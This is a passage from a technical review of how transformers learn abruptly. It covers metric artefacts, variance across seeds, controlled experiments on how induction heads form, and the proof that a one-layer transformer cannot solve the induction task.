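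All four measures changed abruptly at around the same time. Accuracy jumped slightly later than the rest, as one would expect from Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about metrics with a threshold. But the rank also jumped, even though it reflects partial progress. In this run, the threshold made the gain look slightly later than it was but didn't cause the jump.

Even a graded measure can make a steady change look abrupt. Attention weights are computed with an exponential function, so a steady change in the attention score, which compares query and key, produces an S-shaped change in the weight. With 100 positions, if the score for the right position rises from 0 to 2, 4, 6 and 8 while the others stay at 0, its weight goes from 0.01 to 0.07, 0.36, 0.80 and 0.97. A jump in the prefix-matching score alone would therefore not prove that the network's parameters changed abruptly. Rank has a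 similar problem early in training, when many tokens have almost the same score and a small change can move the right token past thousands of others.

The loss provides better evidence because it is the quantity that training reduces, it has no threshold, and Schaeffer and colleagues assume it is smooth. The total loss shows a bump when induction heads form, and it also dropped steeply during the grammar transition in BERT, so Schaeffer and colleagues' argument can't account for either change.

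An experiment with two kinds of attention supports the same conclusion while holding the measure fixed. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained a single attention layer to copy the preceding token into each position, which is roughly what a previous-token head does. They varied the amount of training data. With ordinary attention, the loss dropped abruptly at around 300 training examples. With linear attention, a simplified version without the exponential, the loss fell quickly but continuously at first, levelled off and then declined gradually. The task and the loss were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the network. However, the jump occurs as the amount of data increases, not over training steps.

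Hong and Hong accept that an S-shaped performance curve proves little by itself and conclude that researchers need continuous measurements from inside the model. Others have built such measurements, called progress measures, for grokking and parity.

### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a smooth curve that nothing sudden happened. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that the smooth loss of a language model may be a sum of many small jumps. In their model, what a network can learn comes in separate pieces, called quanta, such as a fact or a simple algorithm. At any moment the network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The share of predictions that need quantum number $k$ follows a power law:

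$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Assume that each quantum reduces the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. After $n$ quanta, the loss that remains to be removed is proportional to the sum of $p_k$ over all the quanta still missing. For large $n$ this gives

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

which is a smooth power law, although every step along it is a jump. Michaud and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.4$ in their experiments. At that value, predictions need the hundredth quantum about 630 times less often than the first, so learning it changes a few predictions a lot and the average hardly at all. If the time to learn a quantum is also proportional to $1/p_k$, the remaining loss falls as $S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ after $S$ steps, and training ten times as long roughly halves it.

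To show that this can happen, they trained small networks on a data set with 500 subtasks, some of which came up far more often than others. Each input named a subtask and contained 100 bits, and the network had to determine whether the number of ones among the three bits assigned to that subtask was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly.

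Michaud and colleagues built this data out of separate skills, but it is much less clear whether ordinary text consists of them too. When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most tokens it improved at several. They suggest that predicting the second kind of token requires several quanta. This may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough small jumps can add up to almost any gradual curve. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) points out that Michaud and colleagues hadn't connected the quanta to the way a network's weights change in training, and offers an exactly solvable model of the same task.

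If one token needs several skills, splitting the data into subsets won't separate them. This is why Kangaslahti and colleagues also split the loss by direction. The table compares four ways of grouping the output digits in their addition experiment. A group has a late bend if its sharpest bend came, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss was already flat:

| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a late bend |
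|---|---|---|
| Loss on each digit | 51% | 0% |
| Change in that loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| Loss split by direction | 97% | 36% |

They found similar groups in a 40-million-weight model that they trained on English Wikipedia. One group contained places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. When they grouped the same tokens by ordinary loss, the only sudden changes came very early in training.

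The late bends are only weak evidence of sudden gains in ability. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues discard the tokens on which movement in that direction raises the loss, which removes about half of them, so the groups contain only tokens that were improving. A model's predictions also depend on all directions together. If the loss on an example drops sharply along one direction while its total loss stays smooth, something may have changed abruptly inside the network, but the model didn't suddenly get better at that example. The method also needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and so far Kangaslahti and colleagues have only used it on small models.

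### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Averaging over training runs can also mislead, because the mean may be far from the score of any single run. If 30 runs out of 100 score 90% and the rest score zero, the mean is 27%. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

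As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of runs that reached at least 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. At the bottom of the range, however, successful runs appeared abruptly once the model had three layers or two heads per layer. The ability therefore required a minimum model size, but only larger models succeeded in most runs. A researcher with one run per size would probably mistake the size at which most runs succeed for the minimum. Using the same seed at every size doesn't help, because it gives small and large models unrelated starting weights.

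Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the two groups were an artefact of exact match. They replaced it with the highest loss on any token of the answer, and the groups remained. This is limited evidence, because one bad digit is enough to ruin the new score too. Their experiments with ordinary loss are more persuasive. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an openly released language model with half a billion weights, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and continued training it on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or more, and above 20%, all runs scored around 25% or higher. At the 10% mixture, the distribution of MMLU loss across runs also had more than one peak, while that of the general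 training loss had only one.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that each model either firmly knows a concept or doesn't know it. The MMLU result doesn't quite support this, since guessing among four options would give 25%. The split is mainly between models that answer in the required format and models that don't. Their grammar experiment fits the claim better. Small models learned to turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" from examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler word-order rule. On test sentences that distinguish the two rules, most six-layer runs scored 100%, and some scored 0% because they had learned the word-order rule. Three-layer runs formed a single group around 70%.

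These experiments vary the model size and the data mixture, so they don't show when in training the runs separate. But averaging across runs can also hide jumps in training curves. If ten runs each jump from 0 to 100%, the first at step 1,000, the second at step 2,000 and so on, their average rises by ten points every thousand steps, with no sudden jump. Averaging affects the curves for copying less. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their training set-ups with three seeds each, and within each set-up the induction heads appeared at nearly the same step.

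### A test for a reported jump

A reader can check most reported jumps with a few questions:

1. Does the jump also appear in the loss on the right answers, or in the number of wrong tokens? If it appears only under exact match or another metric with a threshold, the metric may have produced it.
2. If the score was zero before the jump, how many test questions were there? A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will usually get nothing right on a test of 100.
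3. How many steps did the rise take compared with the plateau before it, and how many checkpoints fall within the rise? The plateau should still be there on an ordinary time axis.
4. Do the individual runs jump, and do they jump at the same point? A single run can't answer this, and neither can an average.
5. If the curve is smooth, does it stay smooth for each type of example and each seed?

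## Controlled experiments on copying and retrieval tasks

The choice of metric can't account for the jump in copying, so something in the network must change quickly. That change is hard to identify in language model training runs, because predicting ordinary text takes more skills than anyone can list. Several groups have therefore trained small transformers on artificial tasks whose best solution they know exactly. These networks are quick to retrain (one group's standard run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop), so researchers can change one thing in the data or the network and see whether the jump comes at a different point in training.

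### Two claims about cause

The claim that induction heads cause in-context learning can mean that a trained model uses the heads, and so loses the ability without them, or that the ability developed because the heads formed. Evidence for the first meaning doesn't establish the second. Barez and colleagues argue for the claim from ablations, from the heads' dependence on previous-token heads, and from the heads and the ability appearing at the same time during training. The ablations and the dependence concern how a trained model works, and the shared timing is a correlation.

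Chen and colleagues' warning about ablation covers one case in which one claim is true and the other is false. The reverse is also possible, since a network might need a part only while learning and lose nothing if someone removes it later. To test the developmental claim, researchers can block a part during training, as Chen and colleagues did with grammar-following attention, or supply it ready-made. If the ability never appears without the part, the part is necessary. If the ability appears earlier when the part is supplied, the time the network took to build that part had delayed the ability, although a different part might have served as well.

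### Counting pairs in a Markov chain

In a Markov chain, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, generated each training sequence from a new chain, usually with two or three symbols and random transition probabilities. Since the probabilities differ in every sequence, a network can't memorise them and must estimate them from the context. A nearly optimal estimate of the probability that symbol $j$ follows symbol $i$ is

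$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is how often $j$ has followed $i$ so far, $N_i$ is how often any symbol has followed $i$, and $k$ is the number of symbols. With two symbols, if B has followed A seven times out of ten, the estimate is 8/12, or 0.67. An induction head can produce such counts by spreading its attention over every position that comes after an earlier A.

Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on sequences of 100 tokens and compared their predictions with three simple strategies. The networks first gave every symbol the same probability. They soon came close to predicting each symbol by its frequency in the context, then plateaued for a long time. The loss dropped rapidly for a second time when they switched to using counts of adjacent pairs. By then the first layer was acting as a previous-token head and the second as an induction head.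 All ten seeds went through these stages, but the timing of the transition varied. When each symbol depended on the two before it, a network with three heads per layer went through four stages, ending with counts of triples.

Edelman and colleagues changed the training data to test whether the intermediate solution helps or hinders learning. They used two-symbol chains in which both symbols are equally common in the long run. In a chain that repeats its current symbol 90% of the time, for example, pair counts predict the next symbol well, but the overall frequencies approach one half and help little. Networks trained on such chains learned much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. Edelman and colleagues conclude that the simpler solution may delay the better one.

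This intervention takes place during training, so it is relevant to development. But the new chains may have sped up learning partly by giving the networks better examples, not only by removing a distraction. In a proof about a simplified network, Edelman and colleagues switch to chains of this type for the second training step because they contain the most information about the right solution.

The simplified network helps to explain why the two layers are slow to coordinate. It keeps only two sets of parameters. For a prediction at position $p$, the score of symbol $i$ is

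$$\sum_{t \le p,\; x_t = i}\;\sum_{j} v_j \, W_{x_p,\,x_{t-j+1}}$$

$v_j$ is how strongly the first layer attends to the token $j-1$ positions back, and $W$ determines which symbols the second layer treats as a match. Counting pairs requires $v_2 = 1$, every other $v_j$ at zero, and a $W$ that matches each symbol only with itself. Counting single tokens requires only $v_1 = 1$ and a $W$ that matches everything.

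If all the parameters start out equal, the first gradient step moves $W$ towards matching identical symbols, but it moves $v$ mainly towards $v_1$, the current position. The gradient favours $v_2$ only in the second step, when $W$ has begun to match. So the first layer receives no useful signal about where to look until the second layer has begun to match symbols. The calculation also predicts that the first layer should temporarily look three or five tokens back as well, although this is useless. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in real transformers shortly before the cliff, which is good evidence that the account is at least partly right. However, the simplified network spends little or no time on the single-token solution, so it can't fully explain the long plateau.

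*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that these results assume unlimited data, because the networks saw new sequences at every step. It also objects that Edelman and colleagues didn't explore robustness to a change in the distribution of chains. This is only partly fair, since they tested their networks on two other kinds of chain.

### When copying beats memorising

A language model can often predict a word either from the context or from what it has memorised. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, designed a task that can also be solved either way. The network sees eight items, each followed by its label, and must then give the label of a ninth. The items are random vectors grouped into classes, and each class has one of 32 labels. The network can memorise which label belongs to which class, or it can find an item of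 the same class in the context and copy its label. Reddy tested copying with new classes, which the network could not have memorised. He tested memory with contexts that were unlikely to contain the answer.

A network with two single-head attention layers and a small classifier on top learned to copy when there were many classes, when items within a class varied a lot, or when the same class appeared several times in one context. The first two conditions make memorising harder, and the third gives more examples to copy from. When class frequencies followed Zipf's law, as word frequencies roughly do, the network memorised the common classes and also learned to copy. Reddy suggests that memorising and copying develop independently at different speeds, and that once one has brought the loss close to zero, little gradient remains for the other.

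To study the cliff, Reddy used training data in which most sequences contained new classes. Accuracy first rose slowly as the network learned to pick one of the eight labels in the context instead of any of the 32, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 3% to 12.5%. Accuracy then jumped to 100%. During the slow phase, the ninth item increasingly attended to labels in general. Attention to the preceding token and to the correct label rose only at the jump.

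The early rise in attention to labels isn't needed for the cliff, although that order suggests it helps the induction head form. Reddy tested this with a reduced model that replaces the two attention layers with three adjustable numbers: the strength of attention to the preceding token, the strength of the match in the second layer, and a general preference for labels over items. The reduced model reproduced the cliff, even with the preference for labels fixed at zero. The two remaining numbers, together with the classifier, also reproduced the effects of the data on copying and memorising.

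Reddy then simplified the classifier too, which gave a loss with three parameters:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\!\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (M-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

$$z = \frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,\xi, \qquad z' = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,\xi, \qquad y = \frac{\alpha e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+N}$$

Here $M$ is the total number of labels and $N$ the number in the context. The parameter $\beta$ sets attention to the preceding token, $\alpha$ sets the match, and $\xi$ measures how well the classifier has learned to recognise the labels. All three start at zero, where the loss is $\ln M$, or 3.47 for 32 labels. Changing $\alpha$ or $\beta$ there doesn't change the loss, because $\xi$ multiplies their effect. But $\xi$ can grow by itself, since recognising the labels in the context rules out the others, which lowers the loss towards $\ln N$, or 2.08 for 8 labels. As $\xi$ grows, $\alpha$ starts to matter, and as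 $\alpha$ grows, so does $\beta$. The loss then drops abruptly.

The model predicts that if every label appears in every context, the slope for $\xi$ at the start is zero, because there are no labels to rule out. With eight labels, all present in each context, copying developed in only two of six seeds. The other four drifted slowly to a worse solution. Reddy also confirmed in the full network that copying develops reliably only when some labels are missing from the context. This is direct evidence about how copying develops, although six seeds are few.

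Reddy's partial solution therefore helps the network learn the final one, while the partial solution in Edelman and colleagues' experiments seems to hinder it. The results are compatible if the effect depends on which parameters the partial solution trains. Picking any label from the context trains the classifier, which the copying circuit later needs. Counting single tokens, at least in Edelman and colleagues' simplified network, pushes the first layer towards attending to the current position, when it should attend to the previous one. The loss curve alone therefore can't be used to tell whether the partial solution learned during a plateau helps or hinders learning the final one.

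### Supplying parts of the circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough test of how a copying circuit develops in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. Their networks had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. Each input contained two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image of one of the two characters, which the network had to label. The labels were random in every sequence, so memorising them did not help. The networks first learned to choose between the two labels in the context, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed at that level before rising abruptly to 99.99%. The networks also did well on characters they had never seen, so they had learned a general rule.

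All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. When Singh and colleagues removed one head at a time from the finished network, accuracy hardly changed. It stayed around 98% even without the strongest head, and was about the same when the strongest head was the only one left. Removing only single heads would therefore have made them all look unimportant. Singh and colleagues also trained networks with just one second-layer head active from the start. Each of the eight heads could learn the task alone, but the sudden improvement came later, so the extra heads speed up learning but aren't necessary for it.

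The next experiments used a network with a single second-layer head and a method they call clamping. At every training step, they replaced one part's output with the output of a perfect version and let the rest of the network learn around it:

| Part supplied from the start | Loss curve |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the preceding token | Similar plateau and fall |
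| The whole first-layer step | Sharper fall, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a fall of about 50,000 iterations |
| First-layer step and copying | Nearly smooth |
| First-layer step and matching | Smooth, with no plateau |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits have to form. One marks each position with the preceding token, one matches the query to that mark, and one copies the label at the matching position. When two are in place, the network learns the third smoothly. When more than one is missing, each helps little until the others work, so learning plateaus. Earlier researchers had focused on marking and matching and often assumed that copying was easy.

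Changes to the data support this division. Increasing either the number of character classes or the number of labels delayed the cliff. When Singh and colleagues trained the subcircuits separately, more classes slowed only matching, and more labels slowed only copying. This also strengthens Reddy's test with eight labels, in which most runs failed even though having fewer labels should have made copying easier.

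Clamping provides information that checkpoints don't. Singh and colleagues also took checkpoints from ordinary training, inserted a perfect version of one part into each, and measured the loss. The remaining parts still seemed to emerge abruptly, including copying, which the network learns smoothly when it learns it separately. In ordinary training the other subcircuits hold copying back, and inserting a perfect part afterwards doesn't undo this. Even with an ablation at every checkpoint, such measurements provide only correlational evidence about how the network develops.

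Three of the eight first-layer heads attend to the preceding token. Removing the other five from the finished network while leaving the second layer's attention patterns intact cut accuracy to 34%, so the network uses those five to copy labels. Forcing all eight heads to attend to the preceding token throughout training severely slowed learning. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of the five normally also help the copying subcircuit form, but they didn't investigate further.

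Clamping also has limits. The supplied first-layer step kept its output separate from the tokens' own vectors, which makes the task slightly easier than in a real network. Fixing weights instead of outputs gave inconsistent results. A finished first layer sped up learning much more if it came from a run with the same seed, because runs with different seeds store the information differently. Supplying a part can show that the lack of it was delaying learning, but not that every network must build the same part.

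### What happens on the plateau

Sudden gains also occur on tasks other than copying across two layers. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a network with one layer and one head to compute moving sums. The input has 16 numbers. The first output repeats the first input, and each later output is the sum of the matching input and the one before it, modulo 17 (the remainder after division by 17). For the inputs 5, 14 and 3, the outputs are 5, 2 and 0.

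The loss stayed on a plateau and then fell abruptly, even though this network used linear attention, which has no exponential. Reddy attributes the sudden drop in loss on copying tasks to nested exponentials across several attention layers. That may be right for copying, but it can't explain sudden drops in general, since this one happened without exponentials. However, ordinary attention, which does have an exponential, made the plateau longer in Gopalani and Hu's networks.

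Four things happened while the loss hardly moved:

- The network found a partial solution. It got the first output right, because this only requires copying one number. Networks that learned addition got the final carry right, and networks that learned to reorder a sequence produced the right tokens in the wrong order.
- The outputs became repetitive. Within about 50 steps, some 80% of neighbouring outputs were identical.
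- The internal vectors at different output positions, apart from the first, became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction). The network computes its outputs from these vectors, so similar vectors tend to produce the same token.
- Attention improved. Between steps 50 and 150, the share of attention on the relevant inputs rose noticeably even though the loss barely fell.

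The repetition can't be explained only as an exaggeration of patterns in the data, because the network still used only a few different tokens during the plateau on a running-sum task where neighbouring target outputs were never equal. When the correct answer was the same token repeated 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau. Transformers apparently learn repetitive sequences easily, but Gopalani and Hu leave open why training produces them first.

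To test whether attention was the bottleneck, the researchers multiplied the attention scores at the relevant positions by a constant during training. Multiplying by 10 from the first step shortened the plateau and limited the peak similarity of the vectors to about 0.6. Making the same change partway through the plateau reduced the similarity immediately. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 made the plateau much longer. The researchers also gave a new network the attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) from a fully trained network and trained only the rest, which eliminated the plateau. The plateau remained when they supplied trained MLP weights or trained embeddings without the attention weights, so supplying just any trained part wasn't enough to remove it.

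These experiments support the claim that slow learning of attention prolongs the plateau. They don't show that repetition or similar vectors prolong it, since nobody changed either of these while holding attention fixed. Both may be side effects of poor attention.

An earlier matrix task shows what ablation adds. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a small BERT model to fill in missing entries of 7 × 7 matrices whose rows and columns follow a simple pattern. For about 15,000 steps it copied the visible entries and predicted roughly zero for the missing ones, and then its error fell sharply. They replaced the attention weights with equal ones and measured the squared error on the missing entries:

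| Model | Normal attention | Equal attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| After the drop | 0.013 | 0.218 |

The finished model therefore depends on attention, while the model on the plateau hardly uses it. But this ablation doesn't show that improved attention caused the drop. When Gopalani and colleagues put the finished attention weights into a model from step 4,000 without further training, its error on the missing entries stayed at about 0.22. The rest of the model evidently has to learn to use the new attention weights before they reduce the error.

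Gopalani and Hu also found that vectors at different output positions were similar to each other in larger models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the average similarity between the vectors at successive output positions rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many outputs consisted of one repeated token, such as a line break. In a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, the similarity was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. Large models therefore probably also go through a repetitive early phase. Without an intervention on these models, these results aren't evidence that leaving this phase causes copying or any other ability.

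### Several transitions in one task

Copying fails when the answer isn't in the context. After "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:", a model has to recognise that the task is naming capitals and then recall Rome. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested a small version of this problem, using 64 classes of items and three tasks, each with its own fixed assignment of labels to classes. Each context contained four labelled items from one task, followed by a new item. The network had to infer the task from the examples and give the new item's label for that task.

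A network with two single-head attention layers learned this in three jumps. After the first, accuracy was between 30% and 40%. The network had memorised the possible labels for the new item but ignored the context, so it had to guess which of three tasks applied. After the second, accuracy was about 75%. The network now also attended to the labels in the context, but not to which items they belonged to. At the third, the first layer joined each item with its label, and accuracy reached 100%. With only one task and the answer always in the context, the network learned to copy in a single jump, as in Reddy's experiments.

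It may seem strange that labels without their items are informative. Suppose there are two tasks, every class has a different label, and no class appears twice in a context. The new item then has two possible labels. If one of them already appears in the context, it belongs to another item, so the other label must be right. With $K$ classes and four examples, the chance of this is $4/(K-1)$, and the expected accuracy is

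$$\frac{4}{K-1} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{4}{K-1}\right)$$

This is 79% for eight classes, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Minegishi and colleagues masked the network's attention so that it could use only the second-stage pattern, and its accuracy matched these values almost exactly. The result shows convincingly that the pattern is enough to reach the intermediate level of accuracy. It does not show whether the network must pass through that level to reach the last one.

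The evidence suggests that the network can reach the full solution without going through the first two stages. It did so when items within a class varied a lot, which makes them hard to memorise. With 128 or 256 classes, the second stage also seemed to disappear, but this is harder to interpret, because with so many classes the second stage's expected accuracy is barely above the first's. Minegishi and colleagues' other evidence for the order of the circuits is that attention patterns and accuracy change at the same time, which is a correlation.

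Giving each layer two heads made the accuracy curve much smoother. One head specialised in the pattern that ignores the context, while the other developed towards the full solution. At around step 30,000, this second head showed the intermediate pattern, but accuracy did not jump. Minegishi and colleagues infer that circuits in large language models may also change abruptly while performance improves smoothly. This is plausible, but here too attention weights may make a steady change look abrupt. They also checked a larger model, GPT-2 XL, and found that labels attend to their examples mostly in early layers and that the final position attends to the labels mostly in later ones, as in the small network's full solution. They examined only the finished model, so it's unknown whether those patterns formed suddenly or in the same order.

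## How many layers copying needs

Reddy, Singh and others studied the copying cliff in networks with two attention layers. The cliff doesn't appear in networks with a single ordinary attention layer. Experiments and a proof suggest a more specific reason for this than the small size of one-layer networks.

### One layer against several

The small models of Olsson and colleagues all had 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers, so within a series they differed only in depth. All the models with two or more layers went through the transition. The one-layer models never formed induction heads, and they learned to use distant text only slightly. For small models, the loss curves of deeper networks also seem to separate from the one-layer curve only at the transition.

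A one-layer model can still make some use of repetition. An attention head can attend to earlier tokens and raise the score of each one. After A B C A, this makes A, B and C all more likely than tokens that haven't appeared, but it is harder to single out B, the token that followed A the first time.

Olsson and colleagues call this comparison weak evidence for induction heads, because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many ways. A second layer makes it possible to combine two heads, but it also adds weights and computation.

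### Mixing the previous token into the key

To separate these explanations, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the whole job. An induction head needs keys that contain information about the preceding token, and normally an earlier layer has to put it there. In the altered models, which they call "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before:

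$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1, and each head learns its own $\alpha$ during training. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 0, each key comes entirely from the preceding token. In the sequence D A B C A, the query from the last A matches position 3, because the token before that position is A. The values aren't mixed, so the head still reads B from position 3 and copies it.

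For each smeared-key model, Olsson and colleagues trained an ordinary model in exactly the same way. Of the one-layer models, only the one with smeared keys went through the transition. Both two-layer models went through it, but the one with smeared keys did so earlier. They say that smeared keys also make the transition come earlier in larger models, but they describe smeared-key models with only one or two layers.

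This is stronger evidence than the fact that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time. The researchers made one small change, chosen because their account of copying predicted it would matter, and it affected whether and when the ability appeared. If one-layer models had failed only because they had too few parameters, the change shouldn't have helped them, since it adds just 12. And if induction heads were only one of several major causes of the gain, part of the gain should still have come at the same point in training as before.

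The result also counts against the rival explanation that the bump appears when a model learns to combine heads in different layers, because a one-layer model went through the transition without a second layer. Such combinations could still contribute to the gain in larger models. Olsson and colleagues grade this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. Smeared keys may also help with tasks other than copying, because any head that benefits from knowing two neighbouring tokens can use them.

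The experiment also suggests that having two layers doesn't in itself cause the sudden gain. The single altered layer still has to develop mixing, matching and copying together, like the three subcircuits in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

### One and two layers on the same task

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) compared one-layer and two-layer networks on an artificial task. Most tokens depended only on the token before them, with probabilities that were the same in every sequence, so a network could memorise these probabilities. But the token that followed certain trigger tokens varied from sequence to sequence, so a network could predict it only by finding an earlier occurrence of the trigger and copying the token after it. The researchers trained two-layer networks to do this but found it difficult with one layer.

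In a simplified two-layer network, the MLP seems to store the shared statistics and the induction head seems to do the lookup. The network adds their two predictions, so it has to learn how much weight to give each. When the triggers varied between sequences, it often relied on the induction head.

Even if a one-layer model is hard to train to copy, suitable weights may exist that gradient descent fails to find. A proof that one layer isn't enough must also cover every possible one-layer solution, since there is more than one way to copy. For example, Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which the first head finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies its position number. A later head then adds one to this number and attends to that position. In A B C A, the first head would copy position 1 and the second would attend to position 2, which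 holds B. This mechanism also takes two layers.

### Why one layer is too small

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a limit on what one-layer transformers can copy. In the induction heads task, the network must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, vectors of length $m$ and $p$ bits per number solves this task on every input of $n$ tokens, then $hmp$ must be at least proportional to $n$, even when there are only three different tokens.

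The proof turns the network into a way of sending messages. Alice has $k$ bits, and Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing $i^*$, and Bob must use it to determine her $i^*$-th bit. The message must be at least $k$ bits long. With $k = 4$, for example, Alice could have any of 16 strings, but a three-bit message has only eight possible values, so at least two strings would produce the same message. Bob would then give the wrong answer for one of them when $i^*$ is a position where they differ.

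Suppose that Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and that Bob wants the second. They imagine an input of $2k+1 = 9$ tokens made up of the symbols 0, 1 and ?. Alice's bits fill positions 2, 4, 6 and 8. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others. The last token is always a question mark:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
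| Token | 0 | 1 | ? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Who knows it | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | both |

At position 9, a network that copies correctly outputs 0, the token after the earlier question mark. This token is Alice's second bit, so anyone who can compute the network's output there can answer Bob's question.

Neither of them knows the whole input, but in a one-layer network they don't need to. A head's output at position 9 is a weighted average of values. The query depends only on the final question mark, which both know, and each key and value depends only on the token at its own position. Alice can therefore compute her share of the average alone. Let $Z_A$ be the total weight on her positions before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, and let $r_A$ be the weighted average of her values. With $Z_B$ and $r_B$ as the same quantities for the positions Bob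 knows, the head's output is

$$Y = \frac{Z_A r_A + Z_B r_B}{Z_A + Z_B}$$

If Alice's positions have a total weight of 2 and an average value of 0.5, and Bob's have a total weight of 6 and an average value of 1, the output is (2 × 0.5 + 6 × 1)/(2 + 6) = 0.875. Bob can compute this without knowing how Alice's weight is spread over her positions.

For each head, Alice sends the average, which is a vector of $m$ numbers, and the logarithm of her total weight. Sanford and colleagues show that about $3p$ bits after the binary point are enough for each number, because Bob's rounding error then stays within the network's own precision. The whole message has at most $C\,hmp$ bits for some constant $C$. Since no message shorter than $k$ bits can work,

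$$C\,hmp \ge k = \frac{n-1}{2}$$

This argument fails for two layers. After the first layer, the vector at position 4 can contain information about token 3, which only Bob knows, so Alice can no longer compute her share before learning which bit Bob wants. Smeared keys have the same effect in a single layer, because each key depends on two neighbouring tokens. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the altered one-layer models, which is consistent with their success at copying.

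### How large is too small

The theorem describes how the required size grows with input length, which doesn't by itself show that a particular model can't copy. Olsson and colleagues' one-layer models had 12 heads and vectors of 768 numbers. If each number has 16 bits, the product $hmp$ is about 147,000. Their inputs had 8,192 tokens, so the minimum product the inequality requires is at most about 4,100. With their vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, Alice could pack 16 bits into each of her positions, but that would raise the minimum to only about 66,000.

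These one-layer models failed at a size that the theorem doesn't rule out. One reason may be that the theorem allows a head to compute its queries, keys and values with any function, while a real head uses only linear maps. Training may also fail to find a solution that exists. The proof is best read as showing how model size must grow with input length. A one-layer model of fixed size must fail once its inputs are long enough, and doubling the input length doubles the minimum size.

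The requirement is much smaller for two layers. A fixed number of heads, vectors of fixed length and a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ are enough if the number of different tokens is no larger than the number of positions. Bietti and colleagues' construction uses one head in each layer. Going from 1,000 tokens to a million multiplies the one-layer requirement by 1,000 but only doubles the number of bits for two layers, because writing down a position takes about 10 bits with 1,000 tokens and about 20 with a million.

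Constructions differ in how they store tokens. Edelman and colleagues built a two-layer network, also with one head per layer, that counts pairs in a Markov chain. They gave each of the $k$ symbols its own entry in the vector, so their vectors have $3k$ numbers. This is easier to follow than packing a token's identity into the digits of a few numbers, but it needs more width.

Even looking one token back is not trivial for a transformer. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects hand-built transformer components, including one that fetches the content of the preceding position. It lists this component for "hard" attention, which puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions, but not for ordinary exponential attention, which always leaves some weight on the others. For one position among $n$ to get 99% of the weight when all the others have equal scores,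 its score must be higher than theirs by $\ln(99(n-1))$. That is 9.2 for 100 positions and 13.8 for 10,000. The required gap grows slowly, but a head that puts enough weight on the preceding token in short texts can put too little on it in long ones.

### Chains of several hops

Copying takes one lookup in the earlier text. Problems that need a chain of lookups show how the required depth grows with the length of the chain. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines one such problem, the $k$-hop task, in which the network repeats the lookup $k$ times, each time starting from the token it has just found.

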